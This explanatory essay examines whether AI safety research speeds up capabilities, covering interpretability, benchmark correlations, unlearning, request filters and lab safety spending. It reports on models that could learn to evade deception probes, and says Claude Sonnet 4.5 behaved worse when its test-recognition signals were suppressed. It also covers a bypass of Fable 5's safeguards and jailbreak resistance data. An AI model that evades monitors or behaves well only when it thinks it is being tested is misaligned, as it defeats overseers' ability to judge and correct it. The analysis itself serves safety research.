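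Publishing such figures can attract investors and show competitors what is possible if the curve is steep. The harm is probably small, because labs constantly measure their own models and advertise their best results. They therefore learn less from an outside evaluator than a government or a hospital does. An outside evaluator is also more likely than a lab to publish the tests a model failed.

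## Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by examining the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, says this work is necessary because people "grow" AI models rather than design them. Even the developers don't know how the trained network works.

Safety researchers hoped that understanding the inner workings of models would help make them safer. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared interpreting a model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code (2021, quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). They thought it might explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

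Funders long regarded interpretability as some of the safer research to support, because describing a finished network doesn't improve it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that its core goal was to understand what a finished network does and why. But he added that many of the more ambitious uses involved influencing training. Even *What just happened?*, which accuses much of the field of speeding up AI, praises the work of Anthropic's early interpretability team as valuable science.

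### Induction heads

The best-known counterexample begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study of attention heads that continue a pattern the model has already seen. Most language models are Transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. Each head brings information from earlier tokens into the current one.

When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two attention heads in different layers work together to predict the next word. If each word is one token, the first head copies information about each token into the one after it, so "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, finds the token with that record and makes "sat" a more likely next word. This also works for random tokens, so the model hasn't just memorized a common phrase.

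Induction heads help explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which lets it learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 Transformers and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved, and switching them off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

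*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later test. With all their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only a little better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to address safety problems more systematically, and they worried that in-context learning makes a model's behavior harder to anticipate. But they also identified an ability that language models need, which is useful to anyone trying to design a better model.

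### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were still clearly worse at language than attention-based models.

Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They tested small models on two tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it had to continue a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the right answer is 2. Attention solved both perfectly. Gated State Spaces, an existing design, got 6.8% on the first and 78% on the second.

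The researchers concluded that state space models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, using a short-term memory of the last few tokens and a long-term store. When "2" arrives in the example, the short-term memory shows that "a" came just before, so the layer puts 2 in the store. When "a" appears again, the layer outputs the 2. H3 scored 100% on the first puzzle and 99.8% on the second.

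Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on real text and measured their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. An ordinary Transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
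|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3, the layer designed around the puzzles, beat the older design by three points, a large gain. But adding two ordinary attention layers to each improved the older design so much that H3's lead shrank to 0.2 points. Both hybrids beat the Transformer, so most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the Transformer didn't depend on the new layer.

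The researchers also trained larger hybrids. An H3 hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open Transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer.

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including several of the H3 researchers, tried to do without attention entirely. They made the puzzles harder by using longer sequences and more possible tokens, and added others such as counting and arithmetic. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, their design, Hyena, scored 97.2%, while the other designs that could run at that length scored less than 3%. The designs also ranked in the same order on the puzzles as on real text, which is valuable to capability researchers because training a two-layer model on puzzles takes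 very little compute.

Poli and colleagues report that Hyena matched a Transformer with 355 million parameters using 20% less computing power. Their detailed results show a saving of about 18% and a slightly worse perplexity, 9.2 against 9.1. Hyena's layers ran twice as fast as highly optimized attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000, but they were slower on short texts. The researchers tested Hyena on language only below a billion parameters, so these results don't show that it would improve a frontier model.

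### What remains of them in current models

Designers of recent models have adopted the general approach but not these particular layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines four families of large hybrids, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2, and doesn't describe H3 or Hyena layers in any of them. Qwen3.5, for example, repeatedly stacks three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) gives the usual reason for such mixtures, which is that a fixed-size memory limits what a model without attention can do. This counts against Hyena's attempt to remove attention altogether.

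Some features of H3 and Hyena survive in current models. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that frontier models with these less compute-intensive layers combine them with either a few full attention layers or attention limited to nearby tokens. Fu and colleagues had already shown how well a few attention layers could work. Like H3 and Hyena, current designs also often include a short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it (*Neural Attention Search Linear*, 2026). The convolution helped H3 solve the recall puzzles, so it may be the most direct legacy of the induction-head result, though convolutions are much older than either design. Tri Dao, who worked on both H3 and Hyena, later co-developed Mamba-2, which Zamba2 uses.

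The interpretability result probably wasn't necessary for any of this. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, six years before Olsson and colleagues published. Other researchers had introduced DeltaNet, the ancestor of the layers that use less compute in Qwen3.5, in 2021 and had already combined Gated State Spaces with attention. Companies also had an obvious reason to make long texts cheaper to process. Interpretability gave designers a good reason to believe recall was the weakness to fix, and it may have saved them some months of trial and error.

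### Using internal signals in training

Recent work brings interpretability much closer to capability research. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to guesswork, because developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and try again.

Suppose a model trains on solutions to math problems written in pirate slang. It gets better at math but also picks up the slang. Goodfire can break down each training update into parts with readable labels, such as "basic math" or "pirate speech". The company wants developers to keep the math part and discard the pirate part. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model still learns the slang another way, but Goodfire says that other algorithms work.

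The safety rationale is that developers could stop a model from learning bad behavior hidden in its data. But Goodfire also promises training that needs fewer examples, which is a capability goal.

The company's first detailed demonstration addressed hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact. A person or an AI system with web search can check such claims, but this is too slow and expensive for large-scale reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used the model's internal activity, which often indicates that a claim is doubtful even when the answer sounds confident. Goodfire suggests that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers over accurate ones because checking facts is hard.

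The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims made by a smaller Google model, Gemma 3, which has 12 billion parameters. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict Gemini's judgments. One probe found the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores served as rewards, much as a reward model's scores do in RLHF. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000.

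The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, mostly because of monitoring and correction rather than a better model. The trained model's own accuracy accounted for only 10 points of the reduction. Inserting corrections while the answer was still being written accounted for 35, because it made later mistakes less likely, and fixing or withdrawing individual claims accounted for 13. The original Gemma produced about 31% fewer hallucinations when it was given the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no new training.

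Scores on standard tests barely changed, although the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemma also made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. The improvement looks like elicitation, since the training taught Gemma to use information it already had. However, the same method might supply cheap rewards for other tasks that have no answer key, and Prasad and colleagues suggest using it to make code and reasoning less wordy. If the method worked as well on a frontier model, the capability gain would be substantial.

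Investors see commercial value in this approach. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced in February 2026 that the company had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI later considered buying it for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's interest seems to have come at least partly from a need to control its AI, so the price isn't good evidence of a capability gain.

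### Does training spoil the monitor?

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training because a model trained not to set off a deception probe may learn to evade the probe instead of becoming honest. The developer would then have a deceptive model and no working probe to detect it. Training a chain of thought to look acceptable raises the same worry. The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* calls training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique" and asks whether Goodfire is managing the risk.

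One commenter there thinks some versions could be safe, because human compassion seems to depend on rewards that respond to what we believe about other people, even people far away, and compassion doesn't usually fade with age. Another says that selecting which parts of an update to keep would help only if researchers understood all the parts. They don't, so the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

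Goodfire accepts that simple versions fail. In its experiment, the reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model in training could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its internal activity. Afterward, the probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing, but admits that this is untested and that many of the tools share the same assumptions.

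The frozen copy is a good safeguard, but a model could still learn to write false corrections that the frozen probes score highly, just as models trained with RLHF exploit mistakes in the reward model. Gemini's checks suggest this wasn't a serious problem over 360 training steps, though Prasad and colleagues say further training might change the result. They also tested only one fault, and a model that was trying to deceive its developers would be a much harder test.

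Nanda defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He doesn't know whether using these methods on frontier models would be good overall, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He would be surprised if labs used them on frontier models soon, because they would have to change highly optimized training software. A commenter on his post asked why labs couldn't use the methods in post-training instead. Goodfire's experiment gives this suggestion some support, since a frozen copy of the model that scores text can fit into training much as an ordinary reward model does.

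### Practical uses

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has also moved toward practical work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team has largely given up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures whether its methods help. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes testing ideas on today's models with tasks that stand in for safety problems.

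Disappointing results were one reason to reconsider. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate, supposedly meaningful signals, had been the field's biggest bet. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that they fell short of early expectations and that simple probes often did better than more complex techniques.

Interpretability's shift toward practical uses makes its safety benefits easier to demonstrate, but also makes it more likely to advance capabilities. Companies will pay for a method that reliably fixes faults in current models. Data debugging is an example. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models and training data, describes how Goodfire used them to trace unwanted behavior back to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the wider capability gains from training. A developer could use the same method to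 find the examples that make a model worse at coding.

Labs also use interpretability to check models before release. Before Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers looked for internal signals that the model recognized a test as artificial. When they suppressed those signals, the model sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was. This kind of audit doesn't make a model more capable, though it may help a company decide to release it.

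No leading lab seems to have published a measurement showing that interpretability made a frontier model more capable. Labs may well keep such results to themselves, but a simpler explanation is that researchers still understand very little about how these models work. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Hilton was criticizing Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who argues that networks are simpler than they look and that researchers have misread them. For example, a neuron in one older image model seemed to respond to both cars and cats but was detecting a V shape common to both.

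If Cammarata is right, interpretability research could advance capabilities more than it has so far. Testingthewaters reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model and raised the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that models could be made cheaper. But even that increase is significant. Under the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, training with a little over half the computing power would raise the loss by about as much.

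The evidence so far does not justify calling interpretability a capability investment. The strongest case is research on guiding training, but the only measured gain there is for one mid-sized model on one kind of error.

### Whether to publish

If capability researchers can use interpretability results, safety researchers have to decide whether to publish them. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, decided to keep its own new research results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that some results would help people build powerful AI sooner, and it wanted its researchers to think without having to justify every idea to outsiders. In 2020 MIRI said the main research program behind this policy had made too little progress. Outsiders couldn't tell whether secrecy had prevented any harm, or whether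 criticism from other researchers would have helped.

In 2023, safety researchers debated whether to publish interpretability research. MIRI's Nate Soares supported the research but urged people to keep it private if it began to show how to build more capable AI. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case. Researchers would first show findings that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and would publish the rest widely.

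This is sensible but hard to apply, as the induction-head paper shows. The paper described a mechanism in existing models and proposed no new design, so a reviewer would probably have approved it. Fu and colleagues used it nine months later. Keeping the paper private probably wouldn't have delayed them much, though, because they already had the recall puzzle from 2016.

Secrecy would also have made the science worse. Olsson and colleagues published their evidence, which they called preliminary, partly so that others could build on it. Researchers outside Anthropic later tested the idea on larger models. Goodfire could trace bad behavior to individual training examples because Ai2 had released its data and methods. Testingthewaters complains that because the leading labs keep their models' designs secret, nobody outside those labs can tell whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to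 those models.

The case for delaying work on training methods is stronger. *Features as Rewards* gives developers a way to use little compute to reward a model on tasks that take a lot of resources to check. They could apply it to a frontier model much sooner than anyone could turn a description of attention heads into a new architecture. But safety researchers also need the details of the method to find out whether a probe remains reliable after a model has trained against it.

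## Safety work that has added little capability

Preference training and chat assistants get most of the attention because they became products. A lot of other safety research never did, so anyone who judged the field by its famous cases would overestimate how much safety research speeds up AI. Some of this other work makes models slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests.

In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues made the best attempt to separate safety work that adds little capability from work that adds a lot. They measured whether scores on different safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, and warned about "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as safety progress.

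### A single score for capability

The researchers made a table of results on twelve ordinary capability tests, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have an average of zero and the same spread, then found the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. The researchers used each model's value on this component as its capability score.

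Here is an invented example with four models and only two capability tests, mathematics and reading:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.8 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.6 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 0.9 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 1.4 | 70 | 55 |

When there are only two tests and their scores tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. Model C is exactly average at mathematics and 1.34 standard deviations above average at reading, so its capability score is (0 + 1.34)/√2, or about 0.9.

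The next step is to rank the models by capability and by each safety test, and compare the rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The models rank in nearly the same order on truthfulness as on capability, with only B and C swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. For jailbreak resistance the sum is 16, which gives −60%. The more capable models in this example tend to be easier to jailbreak.

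The capability score accounts for about 81% of the variation between these four models. In the real data, it accounted for 70.8% among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, so one number describes most, but not all, of how models differ on ordinary tests.

### What rose and what fell

Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. These are some of their results for chat models:

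| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understands long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognizes everyday moral wrongs (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoids seeking power in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46.1% |
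| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer (sycophancy test) | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also worked on the study, had suspected in 2022 that a higher truthfulness score may just mean that a model knows more facts, and the TruthfulQA result supports this. The WMDP result is close to true by definition, since a model that learns more biology will also learn more dangerous biology.

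Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not. But the researchers warn against relying on this or any other intuitive distinction without measuring it. For example, two common measures of calibration correlated very differently with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, but 95.5% for the Brier score.

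A model's Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration, so a lab could report better "calibration" after simply training a larger model. If a model always states confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time, its score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and lower is better. A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that claims 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores about 0.10, because the second term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

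### What a correlation can't show

These correlations describe test results and can't show whether a particular research project made models more capable. Larger models trained on more data get better at most things at once, so truthfulness would rise with capability even if truthfulness research had never improved capability. To find out whether a project did, someone has to test the same model before and after applying its method. Similarly, jailbreak resistance fell as models became more capable, but this negative correlation doesn't mean that improving resistance makes a model less capable.

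A safety property can also improve with capability and still matter. If a model gives fewer wrong drug doses, patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues would answer that safety researchers should leave such problems to scaling and work on those it won't solve. That is sensible if scaling fully solves the problems left to it, but a high correlation between capability and safety scores shows only that more capable models tend to be safer, not that the most capable one is safe enough.

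The study's conclusion about scalable oversight seems too harsh. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers in the field often use, had a 77.7% correlation with capability, so the study concludes that many oversight methods are repackaged capability work. Step-by-step grading suggests that some of them are. But GPQA was made hard so that researchers could test whether people can get true answers from a system that knows more than they do, and a model's own score on the questions doesn't measure that.

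### Newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models, 26 of them released after October 2024, on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. The relationship was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. The main findings held for both the older and the newer models.

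BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions such as who is strong if Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

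They also found that benchmarks scored by an AI judge tended to correlate with one another whatever they were meant to measure, and that the scoring format predicted this better than the subject did. This is a reason to distrust some of these correlations, including their own.

Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was +2% across 18 models. Results also depended on the choice of metric. On a test of spotting unsafe behavior in records of agents' work, one overall measure of accuracy had a 71% correlation with general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a 16%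 correlation.

*PropensityBench* (2025) gave higher safety scores to models that were less inclined to use dangerous capabilities. These scores had a correlation of only about 10% with users' general ratings of the models. So the newer work supports the original study's main point, that some safety properties correlate with capability and others don't, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

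### Robustness and dangerous knowledge

There is more direct evidence that some safety techniques reduce capabilities. One is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. Ren and colleagues compared 63 image classifiers trained this way. Those that best withstood small, calculated changes to an image's pixels tended to be less accurate on ordinary images, with a correlation of −41.8%. This isn't a clean measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the comparison didn't include versions of the same models without adversarial training. But it provides no evidence that this kind of robustness makes a model more capable. Robustness to naturally confusing photographs, by contrast, had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy, so the two were practically the same.

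Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model, so it is nearly the opposite of capability research. Researchers usually test it with WMDP, which according to *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They use MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, to check whether unlearning has also damaged the model's other knowledge.

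The crudest method trains the model to get worse at predicting hazardous texts. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports that this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 64.7% to 26.8%, barely better than guessing. The method also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.5% to 40.8%, a loss few companies would accept.

Later methods do much less damage to a model's general knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and steers its internal activity away from hazardous topics as it runs. On a similar model, this lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the MMLU score only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The two experiments removed different knowledge, so part of the improvement may come from an easier task. A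 method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) preserved far more general knowledge than the aggressive methods, but both models it was tested on still ended up below their original MMLU scores.

Unlearning also tends to be easy to undo. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can train it further, and a few hundred training steps are usually enough to remove existing protections. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to stop models from learning the unwanted material in the first place.

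O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data by searching for terms linked to dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version removed about 8% of pretraining documents. Running the classifier took about 0.8% as much computing power as training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, knew much less about the hazardous topics and resisted 10,000 steps of further training on them. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a frontier model might be better at working out what the filter had removed.

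Filtering virology material out of a model's training data makes the model hardly any less useful to customers who don't need virology. It doesn't improve the model either, so developers wouldn't do it to gain capability.

### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The researchers wrote lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

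Paid attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the first version of the filter without finding a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website.

A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own training. Users who asked about chemistry noticed the refusals more.

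A 23.7% increase in compute is large for a company with millions of users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced it by using a probe to read the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. The probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

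The new system mainly improved on running costs. It needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation, so if the older filter added 23.7% to running costs, the new one would add less than 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but when they measured a previous-generation system themselves, it refused only 0.073%.

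None of this work gave the model a new ability, but it made the safeguard cheap enough to leave on, which matters to a company deciding what it can sell.

### A safeguard as permission to sell

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a safeguard allowing a developer to release a stronger model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for Claude Mythos Preview, but released a public model of the same class less than three months later.

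On June 9, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved organizations. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers screen for dangerous subjects and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic says the great majority of sessions never switch to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs essentially as well as Mythos 5.

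Most customers therefore got nearly the full capability of a model that Anthropic would not have sold them without the filter. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release the model for other uses. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic introduced a better classifier that reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, but requests from professional work in fields such as virology still went to the weaker model.

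Anthropic also needed the safeguards to keep the models on the market. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's protections. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked.

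The safeguards brought Anthropic revenue from general sales sooner and let outsiders start working with the model earlier. They didn't create the model, which Anthropic could already use for its own research. Anthropic estimates that launching with a broad biology filter saved weeks or months. The cybersecurity filter may have saved more time, since Anthropic had made general release depend on it.

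But that assumes Anthropic would have kept its word and waited. OpenAI was already selling a model with comparable scores on many hacking tests, and the makers of image generators had shown in 2022 that companies will release products with few restrictions when customers want them. If competition would have pushed Anthropic to launch anyway, the filters cost it some sales, prevented some harm and accelerated very little. Anthropic seems more likely to have waited in the summer of 2026, because it had just held back a similar model. It would be less safe to assume the same of every lab, or of Anthropic after a year of losing customers.

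Outside researchers using Fable 5 to build better AI could matter more than the revenue. Anthropic had tried to limit this use as well. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy a day after launch when researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. Much of the anger was about the secrecy, so the episode doesn't prove that customers would reject an open restriction.

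Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. In September, it again released a Fable model for general use and kept its Mythos counterpart for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Safeguards had become a routine part of launching a product, which makes safety staff harder to count. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and the launch depended on their safety work.

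## What labs have said they spend on safety

No leading lab seems to regularly publish how much money, staff or computing power it devotes to safety. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

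OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", so chips it bought later didn't count. For example, if a company has secured enough chips for 25 units of computing a year, or 100 units over four years, a 20% pledge comes to 20 units. If the company then doubles its computing every year, it will use 375 units over the four years, and the pledge will amount to about 5% of that. If it spreads the 20 units evenly, safety gets 20% of its computing in the first year but 2.5% in the fourth.

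OpenAI also pledged the compute for work on the problem, not strictly for the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so their work could have counted toward the pledge too. The 20% was never meant to be OpenAI's whole safety budget, because the pledge excluded its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias, which was to continue separately.

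The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments on having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic gave its Claude agents in 2026, but one person said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

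Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, while another said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. All of them said the team received much less than 20%, which fits Leike's public complaint. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

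It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. According to one of the sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could still have been on schedule when it disbanded the team. The wording of the promise allows that reading, but it is difficult to take seriously because the company had just given up its main effort to solve the problem.

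Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theories about controlling future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not defend the 20% figure or offer another.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, 2026, contains the detailed accounts a company must publish before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, nearly four times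 as much as a year earlier. Research and development cost $9.74 billion over the same six months, according to R&D World's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.

The figures for compute and for research add up to more than Anthropic's total operating costs, so they must overlap, presumably because research uses a lot of compute. Safety spending could be in either figure. An alignment researcher's salary would normally count as research and development, as would the salaries of people who make Claude better at coding, and both groups run experiments on the company's chips. The classifiers that screen customers' requests instead add to the cost of serving customers.

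EconoTimes doesn't mention a separate safety expense. Neither does Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile that draws on an updated version of the filing from November. The filing is about 240,000 words long, so it could include one that both missed, although a large one would probably have attracted attention. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent $18.808 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. That total doesn't show how much went to safety, which could be, for example, 1% (about $190 million) or 20% (about $3.8 billion).

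The filing gives more detail on Anthropic's legal duties and the risks to its business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty allows them to spend money on safety but doesn't set an amount. Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that risks take up about 30% of the filing. He objects that it treats problems such as job losses and rogue AI agents mainly as risks to Anthropic and leaves out the harm they might do to everyone else.

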